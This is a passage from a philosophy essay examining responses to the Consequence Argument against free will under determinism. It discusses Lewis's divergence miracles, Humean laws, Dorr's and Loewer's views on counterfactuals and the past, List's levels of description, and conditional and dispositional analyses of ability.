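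Lewis denied that any act of his would have been the divergence miracle. He argued that because he did not actually raise his hand, raising it would have required an earlier departure from the actual course of events. This reasoning does not rule out Beebee's decision as the miracle. Every divergence miracle is absent from the actual course of events, so if absence required an earlier departure, each miracle would need another before it and none could occur. Some event has to come first, and Beebee sees no reason why it could never be a decision. Lewis also remarked that the divergence might have happened in various ways, so no particular miracle definitely would have occurred. But he conceded that in some possible worlds one way would clearly take less of a miracle than any other, and Beebee needs only one such world in which the smallest miracle is a decision.

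She needs only one because she thinks laws, by their nature, limit what people can do. If they do, it cannot be luck that nobody breaks them, and Lewis must show that the strong thesis is false in every possible world.

The objection relies on Beebee's wider definition, under which an event breaks a law if it is incompatible with the laws *given the circumstances in which it occurs*. As Merlussi reports, Shane Oakley defended Lewis in 2006 by returning to Lewis's original definition, under which deciding to bid never breaks a law. Peter Graham answered in 2008 that we can suppose Beebee's brain works so that deciding to bid would involve a few particles travelling faster than light. Her decision would then break a law under Lewis's definition too. Merlussi replies that Graham is not entitled to add that she is *able* to make that decision, since Lewis denies exactly this. Merlussi's reply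 seems correct, but Oakley's defence still has the drawback of keeping a definition under which Elijah's sudden arrival in Babylon breaks no law.

Merlussi prefers to add the principle that whenever people act, something must explain why they did what they did and not something else. He argues that this principle, combined with Lewis's account of laws, yields Lewis's position. Presumably, if the past up to the decision is exactly the past that actually led Beebee not to raise her hand, nothing in that past could explain a decision to raise it. Libertarians will reject the principle, since they think people can decide either way given the same past.

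*Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* sides with Lewis against van Inwagen's charge but agrees that Lewis's view of laws does not rule out miracle-working. It proposes repairing the view with a broadly conditional account of ability, on which what people can do depends on what would happen under suitable conditions. Lewis's 1981 paper gives no account of ability, but twenty years later his *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”* proposed that people are able to do something if no obstacle stands in the way. An obstacle is something that would stop them and would still be there if things were a little different. *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, a blog post on the outline, adds that Lewis was interested only in the ability to perform intentional actions that we don't perform. A locked door is an obstacle to leaving a room. The state of Mara's brain just before she called is not an obstacle to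 putting the phone away, because a slightly different state would have let her do it. The proposal explains why she is able to put the phone away and unable to run faster than light. It less clearly excludes Beebee's miraculous decision, since no such obstacle stood in the way of that either.

Even if Beebee is right, the premise about the laws may still be false. She concludes that compatibilists can either accept the premise and say, with Fischer, that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, or reject it in both senses and admit that people in deterministic worlds are able to perform acts that would break the actual laws. That admission sounds absurd to incompatibilists, and she thinks compatibilists have to defend it openly. It sounds less absurd on some views of what a law is.

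### Laws as summaries

Beebee thinks Lewis draws on two incompatible pictures of laws. On the necessitarian view, laws make things happen as they do. David Armstrong, for example, held that if it is a law that all Fs are Gs, this is because being F necessitates being G. On the Humean view, there are no such necessary connections, and laws only summarise what happens. Lewis, a Humean, distinguished laws from accidental regularities by taking the laws to be the generalisations in whatever true description of the world's whole history best combines simplicity with information. The Humean view makes the weak thesis easy to believe, and the necessitarian view makes it easy to deny the strong thesis. But neither view treats acts differently from other events, so neither supports both halves of Lewis's position.

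In *Humean Compatibilism*, Beebee and Mele explore the consequences of the Humean view. They imagine a scribe, Sam, who records everything that ever happens, and an expert, Pat, who looks for patterns in the list. After the world ends, Pat works out the laws and finds that they were deterministic. But while history was still going on, nothing on Sam's list guaranteed what the laws would turn out to be.

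Fred will in fact have toast tomorrow, but that truth alone does not make him unable to skip breakfast. On the Humean view, the laws partly describe the future, so saying that the past and the laws entail Fred's toast already assumes that he will have it. Beebee and Mele conclude that the laws limit Fred no more than the truth about tomorrow does. They also ask what Pat should say about Fred before tomorrow comes. The past is consistent with many futures, including some in which he skips breakfast, and Beebee and Mele find it peculiar that Pat should have to wait until the end of the world to say whether Fred is now able to skip breakfast.

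If Fred is able to skip breakfast, and the remote past isn't up to him, then the laws must be up to him. This does not mean he can break them, only that they would have been slightly different had he skipped breakfast. Determinism remains true, because it is only the claim that the past and the laws together entail what happens.

Esfeld (2019), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, supports the same picture with an argument from physics. Given a complete state of the universe at any time, deterministic laws fix both the past and the future. Nobody concludes that the laws bring about the past, so we have no more reason to think that they bring about the future. On his view, the motions of bodies, including the movements people choose to make, are more basic than the laws, which are our most economical account of those motions. He adds that if universal laws did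 threaten free will, probabilistic laws would threaten it just as much, because nobody's decisions could alter the probabilities.

Esfeld nevertheless finds it implausible that the laws would have been different if someone had chosen otherwise. He proposes that quantities such as mass, or the wave function of quantum physics, are devices for summarising motion, and that their values at the beginning of the universe depend on everything that happens later. If Mara had put the phone away, Schrödinger's equation could have stayed the same while the initial wave function was slightly different. The difference then lies in the description of the past instead of the laws, which makes the premise about the past ambiguous. The proposal is ingenious, but it requires accepting a good deal more than Humean laws.

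### Whether the Humean reply is too cheap

In *Are we free to make the laws?*, Loew and Hüttemann (2022) think that Humeans can resist the Consequence Argument but argue that Beebee and Mele have not shown how. Suppose Fred is in a taxi to the airport, and it is true, though not determined, that his flight will be cancelled. No other way of travelling would get him to his conference in time. This truth about the future makes him unable to get there in time, because he can do nothing about it. The truth about tomorrow's toast differs only in that it is up to him. Beebee and Mele would need to show that the laws are up to us, like the toast, and not out of our hands, like the cancellation, but that is the point in dispute.

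For a Humean, it is also not peculiar that Fred's present abilities depend on how the world turns out. If laws depend on the whole of history, so does everything we explain in terms of laws. Lewis's own theories imply that whether a vase is breakable today depends partly on the future, and a Humean who accepts this can accept the same about Fred's abilities.

Loew and Hüttemann offer a different argument. Suppose you can vote for a candidate by raising your hand, and she wins by exactly one vote. Her election depends on your vote, so if raising your hand is up to you, her election is too. If she had won by fifty votes, it would not be. Now suppose it is a law that whenever a certain state occurs, you raise your hand a little later, and that the state occurs three times. On the Humean view, the law is true because you raise your hand all three times and there are no other instances. If you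 had not raised it the second time and everything else had stayed the same, the law would be false. The law depends on each of your acts, as the election depends on your deciding vote. So if your acts are up to you, the laws they help to make true are up to you as well.

This argument shows that a Humean need not grant the premise about the laws before we settle whether anyone's acts are up to them. On the Humean view, to say that nobody has a choice about the laws is already to say that nobody has a choice about the acts that make them true, so the Consequence Argument would assume what it sets out to prove. The Humean's reply doesn't show that anyone's acts are up to them. Necessitarians can't give this reply, because they think that laws explain their instances and not the other way round.

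An obvious objection is that if the laws restrict our abilities this little, they don't restrict them at all. Beebee and Mele accept that, on their view, Fred is in one sense able to clear Manchester Town Hall in a single bound, since his doing so is consistent with the past and with logic. They think a Humean can accept this because there is also a more demanding sense of "able". They imagine two model rockets, only one of which would clear the Town Hall if launched. An accident destroys both before anyone can launch them. The past and the laws entail that neither ever flies, but we still say that only one of them could have cleared the roof. Similarly, Fred is able to raise his arm because he can decide to raise it and would raise it if he did. If he decided to raise it faster than light, he would fail. But the demanding sense still relies on the lenient one, because it counts Fred as able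 to *decide* as long as his deciding is consistent with the past and with logic.

That leniency creates another difficulty, which Beebee and Mele raise themselves. Suppose Barney decides to steal his neighbour's cake. In their sense, he could have done otherwise if he decides to go bowling in some possible world with exactly the same past. His character, reasons and state of mind are the same in both worlds until he decides, so the difference looks like luck. Humeans cannot easily explain the difference by the laws, because on their view the laws partly depend on what Barney decides. Libertarians have long faced this problem, and compatibilists usually count avoiding it as an advantage of their view.

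Loew and Hüttemann avoid the Town Hall problem by claiming only that if we already have reason to think people can do something, the fact that doing it would falsify a law does not take that reason away. We have reason to think that Mara can put a phone in her bag, but none to think that anyone can jump over the Town Hall.

Others doubt that the Humean reply bears on the original dispute. In *So Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, Hetherington grants that Beebee and Mele have shown the argument to be unsound if laws are Humean, but he generalises their idea into a modified version, the "so-far consequence argument", which he thinks restores its force. *Humean Laws, Humean-law Compatibilism, and the Consequence Argument* argues that a view which defines determinism in terms of Humean laws is not a proper target of the argument. If so, showing that free will is compatible with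 that kind of determinism does not refute traditional incompatibilists, who mean something else by "determinism".

### What one has to decide about laws

Before rejecting the premise, a reader has to decide whether laws hold because of what happens or things happen because of the laws. If laws hold because of what happens, it is hard to see why Mara would need power over them to be able to put her phone away, and her defenders can use Loew and Hüttemann's argument. If things happen because of the laws, her defenders cannot use that argument. They can still use Lewis's reply, which rests on counterfactuals, not on his Humean view of laws. But a necessitarian who accepts it must explain how laws that make things happen can leave Mara able to do something they exclude. Beebee thinks no such explanation is available.

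Assessing the premise also requires deciding how far anyone's abilities may depend on departures from the actual laws. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* argues that this question is difficult for incompatibilists because, under determinism, no workable theory of everyday statements such as "if she had dropped the glass, it would have broken" can do without worlds that contain a small miracle. Those who evaluate such statements by keeping the laws and varying the past will disagree. But incompatibilists who use miracles to evaluate the statement about the glass can hardly reject an account of Mara's abilities merely because it mentions one. They need a further reason for thinking that what she is able to do must fit the actual laws as well as the actual past.

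Humeans also have to explain how laws that only summarize what happens could prevent anyone from doing anything, since we ordinarily explain why nobody outruns light by citing a law of nature. Loew and Hüttemann suggest that Humean laws constrain us by being especially informative, and that this is compatible with the laws being up to us. They admit that it is unclear whether this works, and they regard the difficulty as a serious worry about Humeanism itself, regardless of one's view of free will.

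## Checking the premise about the past

A compatibilist can also keep the laws fixed and reject line 4 of the derivation, the premise that nobody has a choice about the past. On this view, Mara could have put her phone away, and if she had, every law would still have held but the world would have had a different past. *No Easy Compatibilism* calls people who take this view "multiple pasts compatibilists" and points out that they do not claim that anyone can change the past. They think history would have been different all along, rather than running its actual course until five o'clock and then turning into another history.

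This seems worse than Lewis's view. His divergence miracle leaves almost everything before the act unchanged, whereas a different past seems to put Mara's fever, her phone and even her birth in doubt. Lewis shared this worry. He thought two deterministic worlds like ours could hardly stay only slightly different for long, because small differences have too many chances to grow into big ones.

### How little would have to change

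Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, agrees that small differences grow quickly but thinks Lewis drew the wrong conclusion. In the best deterministic theories in physics, for any finite stretch of time and any margin of error, however small, every world that obeys the actual laws and starts close enough to the actual initial state will stay within that margin of actual history for the whole stretch. So if the universe had a beginning, some lawful worlds differ from ours at every moment up to Mara's decision, but never by enough for anyone to notice. If the past is infinite, the guarantee covers only a finite part of it, though that part can be as long as we like.

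We still need a world among these in which Mara puts the phone away. Because small differences grow, the lawful worlds that stay within the margin until just before she decides will soon afterwards have scattered in many directions. In Dorr's most extreme examples, lawful worlds match ours almost perfectly until now, and then the still air in a room crowds into one corner, or a series of gusts types out *Hamlet* on his keyboard. He doesn't suggest that we imagine such things when we ask what would have happened. But if microscopic differences are enough to produce *Hamlet*, they are probably enough to produce a change of mind. Scientists successfully treat the firing of a neuron as a matter of chance, and Dorr expects such processes, like the spin of a roulette wheel, to depend very finely on their exact starting conditions.

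His reasoning relies on the statistical conjecture that, given the present large-scale state of a system, its large-scale future is roughly independent of its large-scale past. Nobody has proved this even for a toy model, but physicists rely on something like it when they derive equations for the behaviour of gases, and many of those equations are extremely accurate.

On Dorr's view, if Mara had put the phone away, some particles would have been in very slightly different places a thousand years before her birth. The Armada would still have been defeated in 1588, and her temperature would have risen that afternoon just as it did. Some facts about the past would have been different, such as the fact that the state of the world a million years ago, together with the laws, entails that Mara calls. Dorr concedes that we can think about that fact, but no archive or memory contains it.

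Some suppositions require the past to have been different for longer. A big comet could not have hit Washington yesterday unless it had been far off its actual course for weeks, or perhaps years. Dorr thinks we could still keep the Earth's history almost as it was, if we also suppose that some very strange luck stopped astronomers from noticing the comet. Putting a phone in a bag requires neither such a long difference in the past nor such strange luck.

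### Frank's glass of water

This shows only that a different past would not be the disaster Lewis feared. To show that it is better than a miracle, Dorr starts from a puzzle about counterfactuals that arises whatever we think about free will. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that when we imagine a different choice, it seems right to keep both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, but standard theories of counterfactuals cannot do this under determinism.

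Dorr shows the conflict with an argument structured like the Consequence Argument but without the notion of ability. Suppose that if you had blinked just now, the distant past would still have been the same and the laws would still have held. Anything that follows from things that would still have been true would also have been true. Under determinism, everything actually true follows from the distant past and the laws, so it would all still have been true, including the fact that you didn't blink. Dorr knows of nobody who accepts this, so we have to reject one of the assumptions.

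He then imagines Frank, who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is in fact true. Frank is debating Nancy, who wrongly believes that the law has isolated exceptions. If the distant past would have been exactly the same whatever happened that day, any departure from what actually happened would have required an exception to the law. On that assumption, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his whole career would have rested on a mistake, and if you had told him so, you would have been right. Hardly anyone would want to accept either conclusion.

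An opponent might look for an equally odd consequence of Dorr's own view, in which someone stakes a career on a claim about the early universe that rules out the glass. But a physical description of the early universe precise enough to do that would have to give so many quantities to so many decimal places that nobody could formulate it. Dorr's closest example is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass on this particular lectern today. On his view, if there had been a glass there, Lavinia's life's work would have been a mistake. That is much easier to accept, since she chose to make her work depend on one lectern. The cases differ because deterministic laws are probably simple enough for people to believe in, while the initial conditions are not.

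Frank could also use the fixed past to get rid of regret. After any foolish act, he could tell himself that if he hadn't done it, his career would have rested on a mistake, and so be glad he did it. Dorr adds that someone who reasoned this way would make absurd bets about the laws.

Dorr's argument doesn't assume that laws make things happen. He thinks our judgment about Frank's case rests on the law's simplicity and strength, which also help make it a law on Lewis's Humean account. His argument therefore also counts against Humeans who say that the laws would have been different if Fred had skipped his toast.

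One might reply that counterfactuals mean different things on different occasions. Dorr borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Someone looking out of a tenth-floor window can truly say, "If I had jumped, I would have been killed," and on another occasion can truly say, "If I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net." Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that the debate about miracles ignores how far this variation goes. If they are right, there may be no single answer to whether the past or the laws would have been different, and we would have to ask which reading matters for what Mara is able to do. Dorr considers a narrower version of this reply, on which we hold the laws fixed only when we talk about Frank. He finds it hard to believe, because we can mix talk about Frank with everyday history. We might say that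 if Frank had had a glass of water, this would have been the fifth debate running in which only the defender of the true view had one.

Dorr does not claim to have refuted the Consequence Argument, and he calls the version that uses the repaired sense of "no choice" formidable. But he thinks that its premise about the past and the claim about blinking both get their appeal from the idea that the past is over and done with. Anyone who gives up the claim about blinking but keeps the premise has to explain why the two differ. An incompatibilist can say that a person's abilities must fit the exact actual past, whatever we say about what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Dorr replies that a notion of possibility that holds the past fixed but not the laws has no clear role in ordinary thought.

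### Influence over particles

The philosopher Barry Loewer also keeps the laws and lets the past vary, but he bases this on the physics of heat. In the abstract of Loewer (2020), *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, he says that Lewis's diagnosis was on the right track but Lewis's account of counterfactuals was defective.

Ice cubes melt in warm water and never form again by themselves, though the laws that govern the molecules permit it. Physicists since Ludwig Boltzmann, in the nineteenth century, have explained this by distinguishing the glass's macrostate, which we can observe by looking and taking its temperature, from its microstate, the exact condition of every particle. A vast number of microstates fit any given macrostate, and in nearly all of those that fit a half-melted cube, the cube goes on to melt. But by the same count, in nearly all of them the cube was also more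 melted earlier. So Loewer and David Albert add a law, the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, which roughly means a very orderly one. This law, the laws of motion, and a probability distribution over the initial microstates that the Past Hypothesis allows together make up the theory they call the Mentaculus.

Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, explains how Loewer applies this to free will. On Loewer's account, people have influence over the past if they could make either of two decisions and the past would have been different depending on which they made. Influence over the laws is defined in the same way. Loewer accepts that we have no influence over the laws but holds that we have some over the past. Many microstates fit the same large-scale facts, and if Mara had put the phone away, a different one of them would have been actual. The Past Hypothesis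 and the laws of motion would still have held. Her influence over the past is therefore only microscopic, while her influence over the future includes whether a phone rings at the practice.

Dorr holds fixed the whole approximate course of history up to shortly before the act, whereas Albert and Loewer hold fixed only the macrostate at the time of the act and the Past Hypothesis. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale trace. Then nothing that Albert and Loewer hold fixed requires it to have existed, and they have to give high credence to "if I had raised my arm, Atlantis would never have existed". They tolerate this because they don't want to build a difference between past and future into the meaning of counterfactuals. Dorr sees no need to accept this result, since we can explain the difference between past and future in other ways, for example by the growth of entropy.

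### Laws that allow one history

Chen's objection to Loewer begins with strong determinism, on which the laws allow exactly one history. Ordinary deterministic laws allow many, one for each initial state. Under strong determinism, a different past would mean different laws, so if Mara had influence over the past, she would also have influence over the laws. Loewer could not then deny the premise about the past and keep the one about the laws.

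Chen thinks we can't make just any deterministic theory strongly deterministic by adding the exact initial state as an extra law. For a classical universe of N particles, that law would be a list of 6N numbers, which he thinks is far too complicated to count as a law. His own example of a strongly deterministic theory is a version of Hugh Everett's many-worlds quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of a single multiverse. The Past Hypothesis allows infinitely many initial quantum states. Chen replaces it with a law, about equally simple, that picks out one natural state corresponding to the whole set. If many-worlds theories can make sense of probability, which he thinks nobody has yet shown, then no experiment could distinguish his theory from other versions of quantum mechanics.

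The objection limits Loewer's reply but doesn't rescue incompatibilism. Incompatibilism is a claim about every deterministic world, so Loewer needs only some deterministic worlds in which people could have done otherwise. But if our own world is strongly deterministic, his reply doesn't apply to it. There would be no lawful world in which Mara puts the phone away, so on standard theories our claims about what would have happened if she had put it away would be trivially true.

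Chen suggests a repair for the multiverse case. The past of the whole multiverse is fixed, but it isn't fixed which branch is Mara's. If she had put the phone away, she would have come from a different branch. Chen leaves open whether this is enough for free will. Dorr makes a point that supports the repair a little. He doubts that simple laws and a simple initial state could determine which particular person occupies which place in a hugely populous world. They might entail that someone just like Mara calls and someone just like her doesn't. For them to entail that Mara herself calls, it would have to be impossible for her to have been the other person, and Dorr finds that far-fetched.

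### Depending without causing

On both Dorr's and Loewer's views, the position of some particles a thousand years ago depends on what Mara does with her phone. This need not be backwards causation, because one event can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect. Suppose that the universe began in a perfectly mirror-symmetric state and that its laws preserve the symmetry, so that everyone has a mirror twin far away. If Mara had put her phone away, her twin would have done the same, yet neither causes the other to do anything. Dorr accepts this description of the case, though he reports that others have disputed it.

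Dorr also thinks that Lewis can't object, because a divergence miracle happens before the act, so Lewis too must say that some earlier events would have been different if the act had been. To avoid this entirely, we would have to hold the past fixed up to the instant of the act. In Dorr's example, he was in his kitchen until one o'clock yesterday. On that view, if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantaneously from the kitchen to the car, and further miracles would have been needed to keep him from being surprised. If someone had been filming in the kitchen, the footage from 11.59 would have had to change at noon to show an empty room. But his staying at home at noon does not cause the footage to show him there at 11.59. So even this extreme view includes dependence without causation.

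*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel* (2023) sets compatibilists the harder task of finding a theory of counterfactuals that stays linked to causation and the laws, and that gives us causal power over the future but not the past. Dorr loosens that link, so he has to explain the difference between past and future another way. He notes that on many accounts the direction of causation comes from large-scale patterns, so we should be cautious about applying causal ideas to microscopic differences. There is also a practical difference. Mara can call in order to make a phone ring, but she couldn't put the phone away in order to move a particle in the remote past, since she has no idea which particle would move or where it would go.

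An incompatibilist could reply that if mere dependence is not control, then Mara has no control over the past and the premise is true. The premise is true in the causal sense of control, but in that sense "no choice" doesn't transfer from premises to conclusion, as another of Dorr's cases shows. Polly could raise her arm but doesn't, and Quentin is asleep elsewhere. Nothing she can do would wake him, so she has no causal control over whether he is asleep. She also has no causal control over the truth of "Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake", because raising her arm is consistent with that statement and would not cause anything that falsified it. Yet these two truths entail that she doesn't raise her arm, and she obviously has control over that.

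### Running the argument backwards

Under deterministic laws, the present fixes the past as well as the future, and *Reversing the Consequence Argument* uses this symmetry against van Inwagen. Someone who starts from the conviction that our present acts are up to us, rather than that the past is not, can conclude that the initial conditions of the universe are up to us too. Hoefer and J. T. Ismael have similar ideas.

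The paper first states the reversed rule in terms of possibility. If the present state is possible and necessitates a certain past state, then that past state is possible too. This is valid but too weak, because nobody denies that a different past was possible. A compatibilist needs a rule about what people can do, and one follows from the repaired Beta. Suppose Mara can do something such that, if she did it, the world might be in state X. Suppose also that X and the laws together entail an earlier state Y, and that the laws would hold whatever she did. If Y would have been false whatever she did, Beta would imply that X would also have been false whatever she did, which contradicts the first assumption. So she can do something such that, if she did it, the past might have been Y.

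By Beta, therefore, Mara has no choice about calling if she has none about the past or the laws, and if she does have a choice about calling but none about the laws, she has a choice about the past. We need more than Beta to decide whether to give up one of the two premises or her choice about calling.

*Reversing the Consequence Argument* adds that van Inwagen cannot justify starting from the past without accepting views he hoped to avoid, such as that laws govern events or that the past is causally prior to the present in some way that matters to the argument. This goes too far, because he can simply say that the premise about the past is obvious. But it is obvious mainly for facts like the existence of dinosaurs. Few people have any firm conviction that it holds for the twentieth decimal place of a particle's past position, and Dorr and Loewer let only facts of that sort depend on what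 we do.

### What is possible for a person

Christian List, who defends his view in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), also relies on the gap between large-scale and microscopic descriptions, but he uses it to explain the word "can". Suppose a psychologist describes Mara at five o'clock. She is feverish and worried, she hates to make a fuss, and she knows that the practice closes at six. Many arrangements of the particles in her body fit this description. Under the same deterministic laws, one arrangement leads her to call and another to leave the phone in the bag. So the psychological description leaves two futures open, even though the complete physical state allows only one.

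List thinks that what a person can do is a matter for the psychological level. An action is possible for Mara if it is consistent with her history as described at that level, even if her exact physical state rules it out. He thinks such possibilities are real because they are indispensable to the human sciences, just as quarks are real because they are indispensable to physics. He therefore thinks the Consequence Argument makes a category mistake by mixing claims about particles with claims about what a person can do.

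*No Easy Compatibilism* objects that List implicitly gives up the fixity of the past or of the laws without defending this. In the example he gives up the fixity of the past, because the other arrangement of particles at five o'clock, under the same laws, must have come from a different earlier state. List could answer with Dorr's defence of small differences. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* raises an objection which that defence doesn't answer, that possibilities of this kind don't address the incompatibilist's worry. Incompatibilists want to know what Mara can do given everything about her situation, including whatever the psychologist left out.

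Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, answers the charge of a category mistake by rebuilding the argument inside List's framework. He combines each physical history with a psychological one and adds a premise about how the levels connect. Let M be the truth about how states of particles fix states of persons. Under determinism, P, L and M together entail that Mara calls. "Np" now means that p holds in every combined history open to the agent at the time. Alpha and Beta are valid for this N. If nobody can do anything about P, L or M, three uses of Beta yield the conclusion that calling is the only thing possible for Mara, at List's own level.

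The crucial step is the principle Birch uses to connect the levels, which allows a combined history to be open to Mara only if its physical part exactly matches the actual physical history up to that time. Anyone who accepts this principle has already accepted that the microscopic past is fixed. Birch admits that a compatibilist could reject the principle, but he expects many not to, because they agree that nobody can do what is physically impossible. In this framework, though, "physically possible" means compatible with the exact physical past, so someone can reject the principle and still agree that nobody can travel faster than light.

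List anticipated a move like this in 2019. He called it a "dramatic redefinition" of what "can" means at the level of persons, a notion he said we cannot find in the fine detail of physics. Birch replies that we often use "can" when talking about physical events, as when we say we can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. He also doubts that ordinary usage should limit how philosophers build formal theories of free will. The virus example shows that mixing levels makes sense, but it does not show that the exact position of every particle bears on what someone can do.

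List also faces a difficulty about how much the higher-level description should include. If Mara's battery had died without her knowing, her thoughts and feelings would have been the same, but she could not have called. So the description must include some facts about her surroundings and her phone. But if it included every fact, only one action would be possible. List needs a principled way to choose which facts to include, and he would presumably choose those that the sciences of human behaviour need in order to explain what people do.

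## Checking whether "no choice" carries through a person's own reasoning

Someone who finds Lewis's miracles and Dorr's shifted particles equally hard to believe may prefer to grant both premises, that nobody has a choice about the remote past and that nobody has a choice about the laws. It takes a further step to conclude that nobody has a choice about Mara's call. The remote past leads to the call through Mara's fever, her worry and her own weighing of the reasons, and perhaps people can have a choice about the outcome of such a process even if they have no choice about how it began.

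Hausmann's proof of the repaired Beta does not rule this out, because it covers only one reading of "no choice", on which Np means that p would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. Philosophers who deny the step read "no choice" differently, and they have to show that their reading captures what worries us about determinism.

### If she had chosen to

The oldest way to deny the step is to adopt the conditional analysis of "could", on which "Mara could have left the phone in her bag" means that she would have left it there if she had chosen to. David Hume had something like this in mind in 1748 when he wrote that by liberty we can only mean a power of acting or not acting as the will determines. He added that liberty belongs "to every one who is not a prisoner and in chains" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, 2010).

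On this analysis, you have a choice about a truth exactly when you would make it false if you chose to. Early critics of Beta saw that this makes it true that Mara has no choice about the past or the laws, but false that she has no choice about her call. Beta fails because Mara's choices affect her hand but not the remote past or the laws, even though the past and the laws together entail what her hand does.

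Determinism doesn't threaten the claim about what she would have done. Whittle (2010) explains in *Dispositional Compatibilism* that traditional compatibilists such as G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer judged whether people can do otherwise by looking at possible worlds in which they choose differently. Whether something determined their actual choice doesn't affect that judgment.

The rule fails here only because "making something false" means bringing its falsehood about. If we combine the conditional analysis with the repaired N, Mara is still able to leave the phone in her bag, but Beta is now valid, so either NP or NL must be false, which leaves us with Dorr's or Lewis's position. If the conditional analysis is right, then, the argument fails whichever N we choose, and the choice affects only where it fails. Incompatibilists have therefore attacked the analysis itself.

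### A murderer and a bowl of candy

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, imagines a man who shoots another. What the man saw, together with his beliefs and desires, caused him to fire, but if he had decided not to fire, he would not have. Now suppose that he could not have decided not to fire. The conditional is still true, but he could not have done anything except shoot. So Chisholm says we cannot infer "he could have refrained" from "he would have refrained if he had chosen to" unless we also know that he could have chosen to refrain.

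A defender might apply the analysis again and say that the person could have chosen otherwise because he would have, if he had chosen to choose otherwise. But then we can ask whether he could have made that earlier choice, and so on without end.

A better compatibilist answer to Chisholm is to ask why the murderer could not have decided differently. If the only reason is that earlier events determined his decision, the objection assumes what the Consequence Argument is supposed to prove. The philosopher Keith Lehrer avoided this problem in 1968 with a case that does not mention determinism. Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it. But he can't choose to, and he can't touch one.

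Lehrer's example is persuasive, and most philosophers now accept that the simple conditional analysis is false. But it does not show that Mara was unable to refrain, because she has no such aversion to leaving her phone in her bag. A compatibilist can say that a large sum of money would not have got Lehrer's man to touch the candy, whereas a slight fall in her temperature would have kept Mara off the phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this sort, on which our choices depend on reasons that we can examine and sometimes revise. An incompatibilist will reply that, given the actual past and laws, it was just as impossible for Mara to choose to refrain as for Lehrer's man to choose the candy. Neither side has yet given the other a reason to accept its way of classifying the two cases.

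The conditional analysis can also be too demanding. A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, since she did try, but we would normally say that she was able to sink it. One answer distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve. A player at the service line with a ball and racquet also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that it is only about specific abilities, and that the golfer had the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on this occasion.

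Donald Davidson proposed in 1973 that we drop "tried" and "chose" from the analysis, because we can always ask whether the person could have tried or chosen. On his version, people can do something intentionally if they would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. This does not help with the candy, because the man is incapable of having the desire. In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that people are able to do something if they would do it by trying to do some "practically available" action. Presumably, taking a red sugar ball is not practically available to Lehrer's man. But the proposal does not explain what makes an action practically available, which is what incompatibilists and compatibilists disagree about in Mara's case.

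### Abilities as dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, whom Randolph Clarke has called the "new dispositionalists", think that an ability is a disposition too, and that this explains why the conditional analysis went wrong. Conditionals also fail for fragility. A glass that would turn to steel if anything were about to strike it is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. A glass stuffed with packing foam is still fragile, though the foam would keep it from breaking. "It would break if struck" is therefore only a rough guide to fragility, and "she would do it if she tried" may be a similarly rough guide to ability. If so, a better theory of dispositions may give us a better theory of ability.

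On Fara's version, people have the ability to do something in certain circumstances if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances. Mara is disposed to leave her phone alone when she tries to. Determinism does not remove that disposition, just as it does not make an unbroken glass less fragile.

Clarke objects that this is not the ability that matters for free will. The effect of the hidden watcher, who would have controlled Mara's brain if she had started to decide against calling, is like the sudden change to steel. Mara may keep her ordinary capacity to stay off the phone while he is there, but he would never let her use it. Clarke says that if something would prevent people from exercising a capacity, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, then it is not up to them whether they exercise that capacity.

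The new dispositionalist can reply that Mara keeps the general ability and loses only the specific one. But this reply weakens their position here, because the conclusion of the Consequence Argument is that she was not able to stay off the phone *at five o'clock that day*. An incompatibilist can agree that people in deterministic worlds have many general abilities, just as a sleeping pianist still has the general ability to play.

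So the compatibilist has to show that Mara also had the opportunity. Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on how a person is made, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. There was no watcher and nothing restrained Mara's hand, so by everyday standards she had the wide ability too. The incompatibilist will say that the past and the laws left her no more opportunity than the watcher would have. But the watcher would have defeated her attempt, whereas the past and the laws would not have, because if she had made the attempt, they could not both have been as they were. I think this is the right answer for a dispositionalist to give, but it relies on the same counterfactual that Lewis and Dorr defend in their different ways, so a dispositional account of ability still needs their work.

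The account is also doubtful for reasons unrelated to free will. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that it shares some of the conditional analysis's problems and has others of its own. Fara thinks he can deal with Lehrer's candy case, but Clarke has doubts. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, concludes that the new dispositionalism fails as a general account of abilities. Romy Jaster has proposed instead that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act. This deals with the golfer case, since one missed putt hardly affects the proportion. In its simplest form, it deals less well with the candy case, because it considers only situations in which the person intends to take some, and his trouble is that he can't form that intention.

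People who say "I couldn't have done otherwise" are often asking to be excused. Knowles (2025) points out that if they meant only that anyone exactly like them, in exactly the same circumstances, would have done the same, it would excuse nothing. The excuse makes sense only if the external circumstances by themselves ruled out doing anything else. Mara's external circumstances did not rule out leaving the phone in her bag. This argument supports a compatibilist reading of "could" without defining it by a conditional, though it seems to fit cases like a locked door better than cases like a phobia, which is not an external circumstance.

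### Promises, accidents and the unavoidable

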